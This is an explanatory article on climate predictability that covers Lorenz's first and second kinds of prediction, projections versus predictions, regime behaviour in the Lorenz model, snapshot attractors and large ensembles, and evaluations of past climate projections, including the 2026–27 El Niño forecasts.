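A *prediction of the second kind* states how the statistics would differ under another external condition, or *forcing*. Lorenz's example was a doubling of carbon dioxide. If ⟨f⟩ at concentration C is the long-run average of f, the prediction is

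⟨f⟩ at 2C − ⟨f⟩ at C.

This difference is not tied to a date, does not depend on the order in which the states occur, and is meaningful even over an infinite span.

Lorenz did not fix the length T. People who study ice ages need millennia, while farmers care about decades. He found it hard to call a fluctuation of only a year or two "climatic", but he thought researchers could study it with the same methods.

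Lorenz thought that people who expected carbon dioxide to double within a century would mainly ask how the climate of that century would differ from the present one. Some of the difference would arise even if carbon dioxide stayed constant, so answering them requires a prediction of the first kind. He thought that forecasters lacked the skill for this and might have to settle for a prediction of the second kind.

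### How the two kinds became "weather" and "climate"

Many later accounts equate the first kind with weather forecasting and the second with climate prediction. *On the accuracy with which the lower boundary conditions can be determined* (2009) quotes a 2002 version by the climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann. In it, the first kind concerns how a system evolves from its initial conditions while the boundary conditions stay fixed, and the second concerns how the system responds when the boundary conditions change. RealClimate explains the distinction to general readers with a pot of boiling water. Predicting where the next bubble will rise is like forecasting the weather, and stating that water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at about 90 °C at 2,500 metres is like predicting climate.

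The boiling point of water is a good example of Lorenz's second kind of prediction. An example of the first kind is the average temperature of a pot of cold water after five minutes on the stove, a statistic that depends on how cold the water was at the start. Both kinds are climatic predictions, and Lorenz reviewed weather forecasting separately.

The climate of the next few decades depends on both the present state and the forcing. Equating the first kind with weather obscures this and suggests that the present state stops mattering after about two weeks. Hasselmann went on to call human-caused climate change a mixed problem, and Brayshaw describes all forecasts from several days to a few decades ahead the same way.

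Usage still varies. *Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies* (2021) stays close to Lorenz and includes internal variability (variation that a system produces by itself) at many timescales in the first kind. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) contrasts short-term "initial-value predictability" with a "forced predictability" that grows in importance from seasonal forecasts onward. Sorting by lead time fits seasonal forecasts badly, because most of their skill comes from the initial state of the ocean. In *The predictability problem in systems with an uncertainty in the evolution law*, the second kind refers to the effect of errors in the equations. This is a different practical problem, but the mathematics is similar because forcings and model errors both change the equations.

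### Projections and predictions

A second-kind answer is an if–then statement. Lorenz noted that it becomes a prediction of the first kind only when someone adds a prediction that carbon dioxide will in fact double. If several emission scenarios S₁, S₂, … are possible, the probability of an outcome W is

P(W) = P(W | S₁)P(S₁) + P(W | S₂)P(S₂) + …

A climate model can supply the conditional probabilities P(W | S), but the probabilities of the scenarios have to come from elsewhere. Suppose a river has a 10 per cent chance of a severe flood in some future decade if emissions are low, 20 per cent if they are moderate and 40 per cent if they are high. Someone who gives these scenarios probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 per cent should expect a 21 per cent chance of a flood. Someone else who gives them 10, 40 and 50 per cent should expect a 29 per cent chance. A better climate model could improve the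 three conditional probabilities, but it could not settle the disagreement over how likely each scenario is.

Palmer makes the same point about carbon dioxide, whose future increase depends partly on which countries sign agreements to limit it. He adds that some countries might cite the uncertainty of climate forecasts as a reason not to sign, so the increase may itself depend on the forecasts. Over days to seasons, a forecaster can practically take the external conditions as known. Palmer considers volcanic eruptions perhaps the only important uncertainty about them.

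The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate terms for the two products. The IPCC's *Glossary* defines a *climate prediction* as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state. A *climate projection* is the simulated response to a scenario based on social and economic assumptions that may not come true. Frank quotes Kevin Trenberth, a lead author of several IPCC reports, who wrote that the panel had never made predictions, only "what if" projections.

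Trenberth also pointed out that none of the models then in use for these projections started from the observed state of the oceans, sea ice and soil moisture, so their El Niños did not follow the real sequence. He doubted that anyone could deal properly with regional climate change without starting from the real state. But a biased model that starts there drifts back towards its own climate, which distorts the predicted trend. Projections largely avoid this problem by subtracting one simulated period from another, on the assumption that the model's error is the same in both and cancels out. The IPCC's glossary now also includes decadal predictions, which start from a particular state.

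Labeling a projection "most likely" is not enough to make it a prediction, contrary to the World Bank's climate portal. The label supplies a rough forecast of the condition the projection assumes, but the most likely of many scenarios may still be improbable. It also adds no information about the climate's present state, on which the next decade or two partly depends.

### A constant push on the Lorenz model

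Frank illustrates the second kind with the three-variable convection model. He lets the heating r stand for carbon dioxide, doubles it from 28 to 56 and compares the two distributions of Z, which differ clearly. The states of steady overturning lie at Z = r − 1, so the centres of the two lobes move from Z = 27 to Z = 55.

The response to a small forcing can look quite different. Palmer (1999), in *A Nonlinear Dynamical Perspective on Climate Prediction*, argued that it appears mainly in how often the system visits each of its *regimes*, the patterns in which it tends to linger. In the Lorenz model the regimes are the two lobes. Brayshaw's version adds a constant ε to the second equation:

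dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y + ε

When ε is zero, the equations stay the same if X and Y both change sign, so over a long run the system spends equal time in each lobe. A constant push breaks this symmetry. Strommen's *On the response of Euro-Atlantic regimes to forcing and the Palmer Hypothesis* describes how the lobes stay in place, but the system spends more time in the one the push points towards.

The steady states show why. At a steady state X = Y and Z = 3X²/8, and substituting these into the forced equation gives

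X³ = 72X + (8/3)ε.

The table compares the unforced model with the same model under a push of ε = 2.5, which is small compared with X(r − Z), a term that regularly reaches several tens. The last row comes from the linear equations for small departures from each steady state.

| | Left lobe, ε = 2.5 | Either lobe, ε = 0 | Right lobe, ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at the centre | −8.44 | ±8.49 | 8.53 |
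| Z at the centre | 26.7 | 27.0 | 27.3 |
| Time in which small loops double in width | 4.9 | 7.4 | 14.7 |

The centres barely move relative to the width of the attractor, which is about 40 units. But small loops now widen three times as fast in the left lobe as in the right. A trajectory crosses to the other lobe when its loops become wide enough, so it tends to leave the left lobe sooner and stay longer in the right. *Energetics, skeletal dynamics and long-term predictions in Kolmogorov-Lorenz systems* (2007) gives a matching explanation, that trajectories near the centre gain energy faster in one lobe than in the other.

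The push makes the right lobe more likely, but a forecaster still cannot tell which lobe a run will occupy at a distant time.

Palmer's conclusion applies only while the push is small. Once ε reaches about 5, steady overturning in the right lobe becomes stable. Brayshaw uses ε = 10, which visibly shifts the distribution of Z, but at that value a run that starts close enough to the right-hand steady state settles there and stays.

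#### Regimes in the real atmosphere

Palmer (2005), in *Global warming in a nonlinear climate*, applies the comparison to the real climate. A weather forecast follows a short trajectory on the attractor, while a climate change projection concerns how a prescribed change in the equations alters the whole attractor. Winter weather around the North Atlantic also seems to have regimes, such as stationary highs over Greenland or Scandinavia. Palmer suggests that a forcing would leave these regimes intact but change how much time the atmosphere spends in each.

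Strommen reports that this works very well from several weeks to a season ahead, and that forecasters routinely use it. The evidence is less straightforward for global warming. Older methods of identifying the regimes produced patterns that changed from decade to decade, which contradicts the hypothesis. With a newer method, Strommen and two colleagues found three regimes that remained stable through the twentieth century and in simulations of severe warming. The share of time spent in each regime hardly changed, but their persistence changed dramatically.

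These results are compatible because the share of time in a regime is

mean length of a stay/(mean length of a stay + mean time between stays).

A regime that lasts 5 days and returns 15 days after it ends occupies a quarter of the winter. If it lasts 10 days and returns after 30, it still occupies a quarter, but each cold or wet spell is twice as long. Strommen considers the hypothesis confirmed as long as it includes persistence. This is a substantial amendment, because the original hypothesis predicted a change in the share of time each regime occupies. The part that the simulations support directly is the stability of the patterns, and that result depends on the newer method.

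A constant push is also a simplification, because greenhouse gas concentrations keep changing. Daron and Stainforth (2015), in *On quantifying the climate of the nonautonomous Lorenz-63 model*, varied the model's parameters over time and estimated its changing statistics from ensembles of runs with different starting states. Averaging over one long run would have mixed the statistics of earlier and later conditions.

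### Forecasts that rely on slow parts of the climate

For predictions of the first kind, Lorenz was more interested in how slowly large errors approach saturation than in how fast small errors grow. The processes that keep errors below saturation for months need not be the winds that amplify small errors within days, so the two-week limit on weather forecasts does not set a limit for seasonal averages. Some limit still exists, because the averages of a series that never repeats also never repeat, but it may depend on the length of the average. Lorenz imagined that annual means might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year means twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

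Slowly varying parts of the climate make this possible, and his main example was sea-surface temperature. If average weather differs between patterns of sea temperature, a forecaster can use the average for the expected pattern instead of the overall climatology. The forecast then has some skill for as long as the pattern is predictable. If the pattern changes slowly enough, the forecaster may only need to assume that it will persist. Ice sheets are an extreme case, and a forecast that no ice age will begin within the next century is almost certain to be right.

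A simple calculation shows why such forecasts concern averages. Suppose that temperature varies from week to week with a variance of 1, that the weeks are independent, and that the ocean shifts the expected temperature of a whole season with a variance of 0.1. A forecaster who knows the ocean's effect perfectly can predict a single week with a correlation of

√(0.1/(0.1 + 1)) ≈ 0.30.

Averaging over the 13 weeks of a season reduces the variance of the weather to 1/13 but leaves the ocean's effect unchanged. The correlation rises to

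√(0.1/(0.1 + 1/13)) ≈ 0.75.

If the forecast of the ocean's effect has a correlation of only 0.8, the result falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, the usual threshold for a useful forecast.

#### Sea-surface temperature under both kinds

Lorenz doubted that researchers had enough observations or computing power to measure these differences between averages, because weather varies so much under any one ocean pattern. A later European project, PROVOST, tried to measure them with three atmospheric models. According to Palmer, its researchers gave each model the observed sea temperatures and ran it for four months from nine starting states. Even with identical ocean temperatures, the models differed in how strongly the ocean influenced the weather and in how much weather noise remained. Probabilities from a single model were generally unreliable, but the combined ensemble scored better overall than any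 one model.

Lorenz had proposed this design to treat sea-surface temperature as a problem of the second kind. The modeller prescribes the sea-surface temperature, leaves out the atmosphere's influence on it and asks which weather statistics result. The runs would be real forecasts only if the modeller already knew the future ocean temperatures. A successor project, DEMETER, used coupled models of the ocean and atmosphere. Sea-surface temperature was then part of the state, so the models had to predict it from its present value, which is a problem of the first kind.

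So the same quantity can be a condition or part of the state, depending on where the modeller draws the boundary of the system. Brayshaw finds both kinds of prediction in a single seasonal forecast. The forecast predicts the statistics of the lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere, where the effect of the starting state fades within days, under given boundary conditions. It also predicts the particular course of the ocean surface, soil moisture and snow cover, which change over months.

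#### The El Niño of 2026–27

The most important source of skill in seasonal forecasts is El Niño, a warming of the central and eastern equatorial Pacific that recurs every two to seven years and shifts rainfall and temperature around the world. In December 2025 the Pacific was still in a weak La Niña, the opposite phase. WLRN's *La Niña peaks in strength* (2025) reported that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and some models indicated a possible El Niño in the second half of 2026. El Niño had arrived by June 2026, when Brazil's government officially reported it, according to Jornal do Comércio's *El Niño se intensifica e pode atingir nível histórico* (2026). One correct warning without a probability is weak evidence of skill, but it came about six months ahead rather than two weeks.

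The subsurface ocean provides much of the memory. Kelvin waves are pulses of warm subsurface water that travel east along the equator. Análisis' *El Niño* (2026) describes three between January and June 2026, which were up to 3 °C warmer than normal and heated the eastern Pacific before the main event.

The peak strength of an El Niño remains uncertain even when its strength in autumn is known. NOAA measures that strength by how much the central equatorial Pacific has warmed relative to the tropics as a whole. The Watchers' *El Niño reaches 2.0°C on NOAA's index* (2026) gives the average for August to October as 1.97 °C, compared with 2.07 °C at the same point in 1997. The events of 1997, 2015 and 1982 gained 0.21, 0.45 and 0.76 °C between that season and their peaks. The same gains would take the 2026 event to 2.18, 2.42 or 2.73 °C, and only the last exceeds NOAA's 2.5 °C threshold for a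 historic event.

NOAA's probabilities reflect this uncertainty. The table combines its October probabilities, reported by The Watchers, with its 12 November update, reported in Diario Huarpe's *El Niño sigue creciendo y la NOAA advierte que podría romper récords* (2026) and MundoNow's *El Niño Could Reach Historic Intensity* (2026).

| Three-month average | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | At least 2.5 °C | 83% in October, about 60% in November |
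| November 2026–January 2027 | At least 2.5 °C | 70% in October, about 60% in November |
| January–March 2027 | Strong or very strong El Niño | More than 79% |
| April–June 2027 | El Niño | 38% |
| April–June 2027 | Neutral | 61% |
| June–August 2027 | Neutral | 61% |
| June–August 2027 | La Niña | 33% |

The forecast has high confidence for the coming winter and much lower confidence for the following summer. It also concerns the ocean, and even a very strong El Niño only makes its typical effects on the weather more likely, according to the bulletin quoted by Jornal do Comércio. NOAA expects a wetter winter than usual across the southern United States, but MundoNow notes that this does not determine how many storms a given city will get.

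Seasonal skill also varies from year to year. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls it "modest" for 2025, partly because there was no strong El Niño or La Niña. We would expect this from the calculation above, because when the Pacific is close to normal, the average weather for the current ocean pattern is close to climatology, and a forecaster gains little by using it. ECMWF also reports less progress in forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 than for week 2. By then, most of the information from the atmosphere's starting state has been lost, and averaging over a single week is not enough to reveal much of the ocean's influence.

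### Why memory makes the second kind harder

Lorenz concluded that the more predictable the climate is in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second, a result he thought might be unexpected.

Next year is predictable only if the present state makes it differ from an average year in a known way, so a predictable year is not representative of the long-run climate. Suppose a modeller simulates one year with today's carbon dioxide and one with twice as much, and an El Niño occurs in only one of them. The difference between the two years reflects both El Niño and the extra carbon dioxide. To separate the two effects, the modeller has to run the model well past the time when its starting state helps predict its later states. Lorenz therefore recommended that runs for predictions of the second kind extend beyond the range of predictability of the first kind.

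A standard statistical model makes the trade-off explicit. Let a quantity have variance σ², and let the correlation between its values a time t apart be e^(−t/τ), where τ measures its memory. A forecaster who knows today's value can predict the value at time t with a correlation of e^(−t/τ), which stays above 0.6 until t ≈ 0.51τ. Averaging over a run much longer than τ leaves a variance of about 2σ²τ/T, where T is the length of the run. The difference between two independent runs, one for each concentration of carbon dioxide, therefore has a standard error of

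σ√(4τ/T).

To reduce this to 0.1σ, each run has to last 400τ.

| Memory τ | First kind: correlation above 0.6 for | Second kind: length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2.6 days | 5.5 years |
| 6 months | 3.1 months | 200 years |
| 10 years | 5.1 years | 4,000 years |

Both columns are proportional to τ, so a system that allows forecasts ten times as far ahead also requires runs ten times as long. This was a severe obstacle in 1975. Large climate models then ran at most about a hundred times faster than real time, so a 200-year run would have taken at least two years.

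Lorenz suggested removing the slow parts from the model, for example by holding sea-surface temperature fixed while doubling carbon dioxide. He noted that this is valid only if carbon dioxide does not act by changing the sea temperature. Carbon dioxide does warm the ocean, so fixing the temperature removes much of the effect that the experiment is meant to measure. The method also does not help when a system keeps the same statistics for a long time without any obviously slow component, a behaviour that Lorenz called almost-intransitivity.

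Modellers can also replace one long run with many shorter ones, but the starting states must then cover the full range of slow variation. A hundred short runs that all begin with today's ocean share the same unrepresentative start. Observations must also cover this variation, but there are fewer remedies when they don't, because the real climate has produced only one history and researchers can extend the record only by waiting.

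## Separating the response to forcing from internal variability

Under constant forcing, a modeller can find the climate by averaging one long run. This fails when the forcing keeps changing, because the early part of the run belongs to a different climate from the late part. Suppose a place warms steadily by 0.3 °C per decade. The average of the past thirty years then describes the climate of fifteen years ago and is 0.45 °C too cold for today. The 0.9 °C of warming over those thirty years would also produce a standard deviation of 0.9/√12 ≈ 0.26 °C, even if the place had no internal variability.

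*The Theory of Parallel Climate Realizations* (Tél, Bódai and colleagues, 2020) compares the average over a window of length τ in a single run with the average over many runs at the window's midpoint. Under constant forcing, the difference is zero on average, and its spread shrinks as 1/√τ. For the temperature of one region in PlaSim, a climate model of intermediate complexity, a window of about 200 years brings the two averages within roughly 0.1 °C of each other. In a changing climate, the spread still shrinks as the window gets longer, but the average difference grows, because centring the window only removes the error from a linear trend.

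### Snapshot attractors

The alternative is to average over many runs at a single date. Imagine many copies of the Earth with the same physical laws and the same history of forcing, but different weather. If they started long enough ago, their states on 1 July 2040 form a distribution that no longer depends on how they started. The set of these states is the *snapshot attractor* for that date. With N runs, the average of a quantity A at time t is

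⟨A(t)⟩ = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ(t).

The forced response is the change in this distribution over time, and the internal variability is its spread on a given date. *Predictability of climate* (Leith, 1978) had already defined climate by averages over an ensemble. Tél and colleagues credit Leith with the idea of parallel climate histories, but note that he lacked the mathematical tools to fully develop it.

A linear equation shows how the starting state drops out. Let x relax towards a forcing that rises steadily, F(t) = bt:

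dx/dt = (F(t) − x)/τ, with the solution x(t) = b(t − τ) + ce^(−t/τ).

Here τ is the relaxation time, and only c depends on the starting state. The term containing c decays, so every run converges to b(t − τ), which lags the forcing by τ. The snapshot attractor of this equation is a single moving point, whereas in a chaotic system it is a moving cloud of states within which each run continues to wander.

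Tél and colleagues illustrate this with a three-variable model of the westerly winds that Lorenz published in 1984. A million runs started from random states converged on the snapshot attractor in five years. The temperature contrast between equator and pole, which drives the winds, then fell for 150 years. The average wind across the runs rose slightly, with strong irregular swings, but a single run showed hardly any trend.

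PlaSim, which has about 100,000 variables, took longer to settle. Forty runs began with the Carpathian Basin at about 5 °C, and their average took about 150 years to settle at 2 °C. Carbon dioxide started to rise in year 600 and doubled within a century. In year 650, the runs ranged from 2 to 6 °C, with an average of 3.8 °C. The averages of two more sets of runs, started in years 570 and 1020, also converged to that of the first set after about 150 years. Tél and colleagues conclude that temperatures outside the range of 2–6 °C had practically no chance of occurring in year 650. Forty runs are too few to support that conclusion, because an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent would not appear in any of them 67 per cent of the time.

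Drótos, Bódai and Tél (2015), in *Probabilistic concepts in a changing climate*, argue that only snapshot attractors allow mathematically sound statements about averages and variances at one moment of a changing climate. *The evolution of a non-autonomous chaotic system under non-periodic forcing* (2023) objects that today's snapshot attractor includes many states that observations have already ruled out, and therefore overstates the variability of the near future. The paper instead follows the states that could develop from today's uncertain state.

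That distribution depends on how much the observers know, so two research groups with different measurements would arrive at two different climates. Drótos and Bódai (2025) propose a compromise in *On defining climate by means of an ensemble*, which is to fix the slowest parts of the system, such as the deep ocean, near their actual state and let the faster parts converge. This requires a gap between processes that settle within decades and those that take centuries, and earlier studies suggest such a gap may exist. A climate defined this way can change without forcing as its slow parts drift. The compromise suits questions about the coming decades, where the ocean's present state still matters, while the full snapshot attractor suits pure predictions of the second kind.

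### Large ensembles

Modellers approximate a snapshot attractor with a *single-model large ensemble*, many runs of the same model under the same forcing from slightly different starting states. Drótos and Bódai describe 192 PlaSim runs whose starting states differed by about 0.001 hPa in surface pressure, a millionth of its value and less than standard instruments can detect. The average of these runs eventually became practically the same as that of runs started six centuries earlier. Changing the last digit the computer stores would also be enough, because small errors in the atmosphere grow to saturation within weeks.

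The ocean's starting state affects a simulation for longer than the atmosphere's does. Deser, Phillips and colleagues (2010), in *Uncertainty in climate change projections*, used the American model CCSM3 to run forty simulations of the period from 2000 to 2060, with carbon dioxide rising from about 380 to 570 parts per million. All the runs started with the same ocean state, but their starting atmospheric states were taken from different days in December 1999 and January 2000. The ocean's starting state influenced the heat content of its upper layers for six to seven years, so the team analysed the results only from 2005 onward.

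The runs differed greatly at regional scale. The standard deviation of the winter temperature change between 2005 and 2060 reached 1–2 °C over the high-latitude northern continents. The table shows the average winter trend for parts of northern Europe, northern Asia and the North Atlantic. The last column is calculated by assuming that the trends follow a normal distribution.

| Quantity | Average trend, in standard deviations among runs | Share of runs with a trend in the opposite direction |
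|---|---|---|
| Sea-level pressure | About 0.5 | 31% |
| Precipitation | About 0.9 | 18% |
| Temperature | About 3.5 | 0.02% |

The global mean temperature differed much less among runs. Warming was detectable in a single run within about ten years, with "detectable" meaning that the forced change is at least twice the standard deviation among runs. If the warming continued at the same rate, it would reach about eleven standard deviations by 2060.

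To find the source of the regional differences, Deser and colleagues ran the atmospheric part of the model for 10,000 years with the same seasonal cycle of ocean temperatures every year. They cut the run into 178 segments of 56 years and calculated the trend in each. Outside the tropics, the pressure trends varied about as much as in the forty runs with a changing ocean, and so did temperature trends over most land areas. Weather fluctuations that last only a few weeks can therefore make half-century trends differ widely. Simple statistics give the same result. If winters vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, the change given by a linear fit over n winters has a standard deviation of about σ√(12/n). For σ = 3 °C and n = 56, this is 1.4 °C.

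Deser and colleagues also estimated that internal variability causes at least half of the spread between the trends that 21 other climate models projected. So two models can disagree about a region even if they respond to carbon dioxide in the same way. But Deser, Knutti and colleagues caution in *Communication of the role of natural variability in future North American climate* (2012) against treating every projection as equally uncertain. Natural variability limits fifty-year projections in many parts of North America, but not for every place and variable.

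More recent ensembles cover several emission scenarios. The German model MPI-ESM1.2-LR has 50 runs for each of four scenarios. Averaging the 50 reduces the noise to 1/√50, or 14 per cent, of that in a single run. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) reports that the model's internal variability is comparable to that observed for surface temperature and slightly too small for precipitation. This comparison matters because a model with too little variability would make regional projections look more certain than they are.

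Large ensembles can also show whether the variability itself changes. *Physical Processes Driving Year-to-Year Surface Temperature Variability Changes in a Warming Climate* (2026) calculates the standard deviation of temperature among 40 runs separately for each year from 1920 to 2100. With 40 runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about 11 per cent, so those for two single years must differ by roughly a third before the change can be distinguished from sampling error. Relationships between distant places can change too. In PlaSim, winters with strong westerlies over the Atlantic tend to be colder and drier around the Mediterranean. Tél and colleagues found that the link with temperature almost disappeared when carbon dioxide doubled, while the link with precipitation stayed the same. A correlation calculated over time in a single run would have mixed data from the two climates.

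Researchers also need ways to estimate the forced response from the single record of the real climate. *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* (2026) tests several methods on large ensembles. It applies each method to one run at a time, as if that run were the observed record, and compares the estimate with the average of all the runs. The differences between the estimates show how sensitive a method is to internal variability.

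### How many samples a shift requires

Suppose that a quantity has the same standard deviation σ in two climates, and that a researcher has n independent samples from each. The difference between the two sample means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a shift of dσ to equal two standard errors,

dσ = 2σ√(2/n), and therefore n = 8/d².

Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation requires 32 samples from each climate, and detecting a shift of a tenth requires 800. Even with these sample sizes, the researcher would miss a real shift of that size about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below two standard errors as above. Raising the chance of detection to about five in six requires n = 18/d² samples from each climate, where d is the shift in standard deviations. This gives 72 samples for the larger shift and 1,800 for the smaller.

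As in seasonal forecasts, averaging reduces the noise but leaves a shared shift unchanged. The next table assumes that every place warms by 0.02 °C a year, that yearly values at one place are independent with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, and that the globe consists of 50 independent regions. With one value from each climate (n = 1), the warming must reach 2√2 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations.

| Average over | Standard deviation | Warming required | Time required |
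|---|---|---|---|
| One place, one year | 0.80 °C | 2.26 °C | 113 years |
| One place, ten years | 0.25 °C | 0.72 °C | 36 years |
| Globe, one year | 0.11 °C | 0.32 °C | 16 years |
| Globe, ten years | 0.04 °C | 0.10 °C | 5 years |

The last figure is theoretical, since two separate decades are at least ten years apart. All the gains from averaging are smaller in practice, because neighbouring years and regions are correlated. Averaging also helps less when the shift varies from place to place. Precipitation in CCSM3 generally increased at high latitudes and decreased in the subtropics, so a global average cancels much of the change. With about five runs, global warming relative to 2005 was detectable within a year, but a change in global precipitation became detectable only in the mid-2020s with similarly few runs.

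Deser and colleagues used n = 8/d² to calculate how many model runs it takes to detect each regional change, where σ is the standard deviation among runs of the change between two decades. For temperature they used 4 instead of 8, because the direction of change was not in doubt. For changes between 2005–2014 and 2051–2060, fewer than three runs were enough for temperature almost everywhere. Winter pressure took six to nine runs where the change was largest outside the tropics, and more than 15 in many other areas. For 2028–2037, half as far ahead, temperature took three to nine runs over parts of North America and Eurasia, and all forty runs were too few to detect the change in winter pressure over most of the Northern Hemisphere. These larger numbers fit the formula, in which halving the shift quadruples the number of runs needed.

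### Natural fluctuations as a guide to the response

Running a model dozens of times under each forcing takes a lot of computing time. In 1975 Leith suggested estimating a climate's response to a small forcing from its natural fluctuations. The idea comes from the *fluctuation–dissipation theorem* of statistical physics, which relates how a system recovers from its own random disturbances to how it reacts to an outside force.

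Suppose that random weather disturbs a temperature anomaly x, which then decays at the rate x/τ. A constant push f shifts the average until the decay balances it, at x = fτ. The memory τ is visible in the unforced record, where the correlation between values a time t apart is e^(−t/τ). The area under this curve is τ, so

shift in the mean = f ∫₀^∞ C(t)/C(0) dt,

where C(t) is the covariance between values a time t apart. If anomalies decay with τ = 5 months, and an extra source of heat warms the place by 0.1 °C a month, the average temperature will rise by 0.5 °C. With many variables, C(t) becomes a matrix and the same formula holds with C(t)C(0)⁻¹ in place of the ratio.

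According to *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019), Leith showed that the fluctuation-dissipation theorem applies to certain idealised turbulent flows if their states follow a normal distribution and their statistics do not change over time. Other researchers later used the theorem to predict how climate models respond to a brighter sun, more carbon dioxide or local heating. The predictions matched the models' responses well qualitatively, but did not match their exact size.

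One reason is that the real climate gains energy from the sun and loses it through friction, so it is not in the equilibrium that the classical theorem assumes. The attractor of such a system can have no volume, as in Lorenz's three-variable convection model. A push then generally moves the state off the attractor into a region that the unforced system never visits, so the unforced record contains no direct information about what happens there. The formula also assumes that the response is proportional to the push, which is not true for large pushes. In the convection model, a constant push of about 5 makes steady overturning in one lobe stable, which the formula would not predict.

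Short records are a further obstacle. With τ = 10 years, successive yearly values have a correlation of 0.90. A century of data gives this correlation a standard error of about 0.04, and one standard error either way corresponds to τ between about 7 and 18 years. The predicted response has the same uncertainty. Slow parts of the climate respond most to a given forcing, but their memory is also the hardest to measure.

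Modellers can avoid assuming equilibrium by using the response theory of the mathematical physicist David Ruelle. They apply one test forcing to an ensemble and use the result to work out how the ensemble average responds over time to a brief push. They can then add up such responses to predict the effect of any other small forcing. Tél and colleagues report that other researchers have done this with PlaSim and with a more complex climate model. The method still requires forced runs, but not a new ensemble for every scenario.

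### The record of past projections

Projections can also be compared with later observations. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with observations from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming and three too little.

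This comparison tests the model's physics and the modeller's guess about future emissions together. A prediction of the second kind concerns only the response to a given forcing, so Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of forcing,

3.7 W/m² × ΔT/ΔF,

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing and 3.7 W/m² is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. By this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

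The best-known case is the projection the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988. Scenario B, which they considered the most plausible, overestimated the later warming by about 54 per cent. Its forcing grew 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mainly because of methane and halocarbons. Adjusting for this difference (1.54 divided by 1.27) reduces the overestimate to about 21 per cent, which is within the uncertainty. Part of the original 54 per cent may come from comparing the model's air temperatures with observations that use water temperatures over the ocean. Models show about 7 per cent less warming when measured the same way as the observations, which would by itself reduce the overestimate to about 43 per cent.

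The correction did not improve every projection. The table gives skill scores, on which a forecast of no warming scores 0 and a perfect projection scores 1.

| Projection | Skill for warming over time | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
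| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average skill stayed the same, although more projections counted as consistent. Several early models had been right partly because two errors cancelled. They omitted the time the ocean takes to absorb heat, which made them warm too much for a given forcing, but they also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide. Scenario C did badly because it assumed almost constant forcing after 2000, and the simple ratio of warming to forcing does not work in that case. Uncertainty about the real forcing also widens the confidence intervals, so projections count as consistent more easily.

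The results are nevertheless good evidence that models can predict the response of global temperature to forcing decades ahead. They provide little evidence about regional climate, where internal variability hides the response for longer. Even for the global mean, Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main comparison because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

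The comparison also ends before the exceptionally warm years 2023 to 2025. Three years can change a long trend only slightly. If each were 0.2 °C above the trend line for 1988–2025, they would raise the fitted trend by about 0.02 °C per decade, compared with a typical warming rate of 0.2 °C per decade. Because the years are consecutive, a single El Niño can affect more than one of them. A large ensemble is a better test than the trend because it shows how often internal variability alone produces three such years under the actual forcing. If almost no run contains them, either the estimate of the forcing or the model's response to it is probably wrong.

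## When the statistics themselves cannot be predicted

Averaging over many runs describes a climate only if all the runs belong to the same climate. In Lorenz's convection model with r = 24.1, some runs stay irregular and others settle into steady overturning, so the combined histogram depends on how many runs started in each group. Even when a system has a single set of long-run statistics, forecasts of those statistics can fail if a gradual forcing tips the system into another state, if the model's equations are slightly wrong, or if conditions leave the range of the data on which the forecast relies.

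### Several possible climates

Lorenz called a system *transitive* if it has only one stable set of infinitely long-term statistics, and *intransitive* if it has two or more. Which set an intransitive system ends up with depends on its history and may be a matter of chance. An *almost intransitive* system is a transitive one in which different sets of statistics persist for long periods, but not forever. Lorenz wrote in 1970, in a sentence quoted on Iowa State University's *Climate Predictability* page, that both extremely simple and very complicated equations can behave this way, and that the change from one mode to the other is more or less abrupt.

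Lorenz's physical example was the dishpan experiment, in which a rotating pan of water, warmer at the rim than at the centre, imitates atmospheric circulation. Some of these experiments are transitive and others intransitive. In some, the flow shifts back and forth very slowly between patterns, although nothing in the pan obviously requires slow change. Lorenz used the term "almost intransitive" only for such cases, not for fluctuations caused by a slow-changing component such as the ocean.

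The climate may be almost intransitive, with glacial and interglacial periods as its two regimes. Suppose the average temperature is 10 °C in one regime and 15 °C in the other, and the climate switches at random after an average of 10,000 years in each. The long-run mean is 12.5 °C, but hardly any century has that average. The probability that a 150-year record contains no switch is e^(−150/10,000) ≈ 98.5 per cent. Observers with a record that contains no switch could not tell whether the system was transitive, almost intransitive or intransitive.

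Models did not settle the question in 1975. Some of the simplest climate models had two steady states that resembled glacial and interglacial climates, but Lorenz pointed out that changing one uncertain constant can easily turn a simple transitive model into an intransitive one. Large models were more trustworthy but too slow to run from one regime to the other. Almost-intransitivity can also mislead researchers who are studying other questions. For example, they may attribute a spontaneous change of regime to sea-surface temperature, or miss its real effect because a change of regime cancels it.

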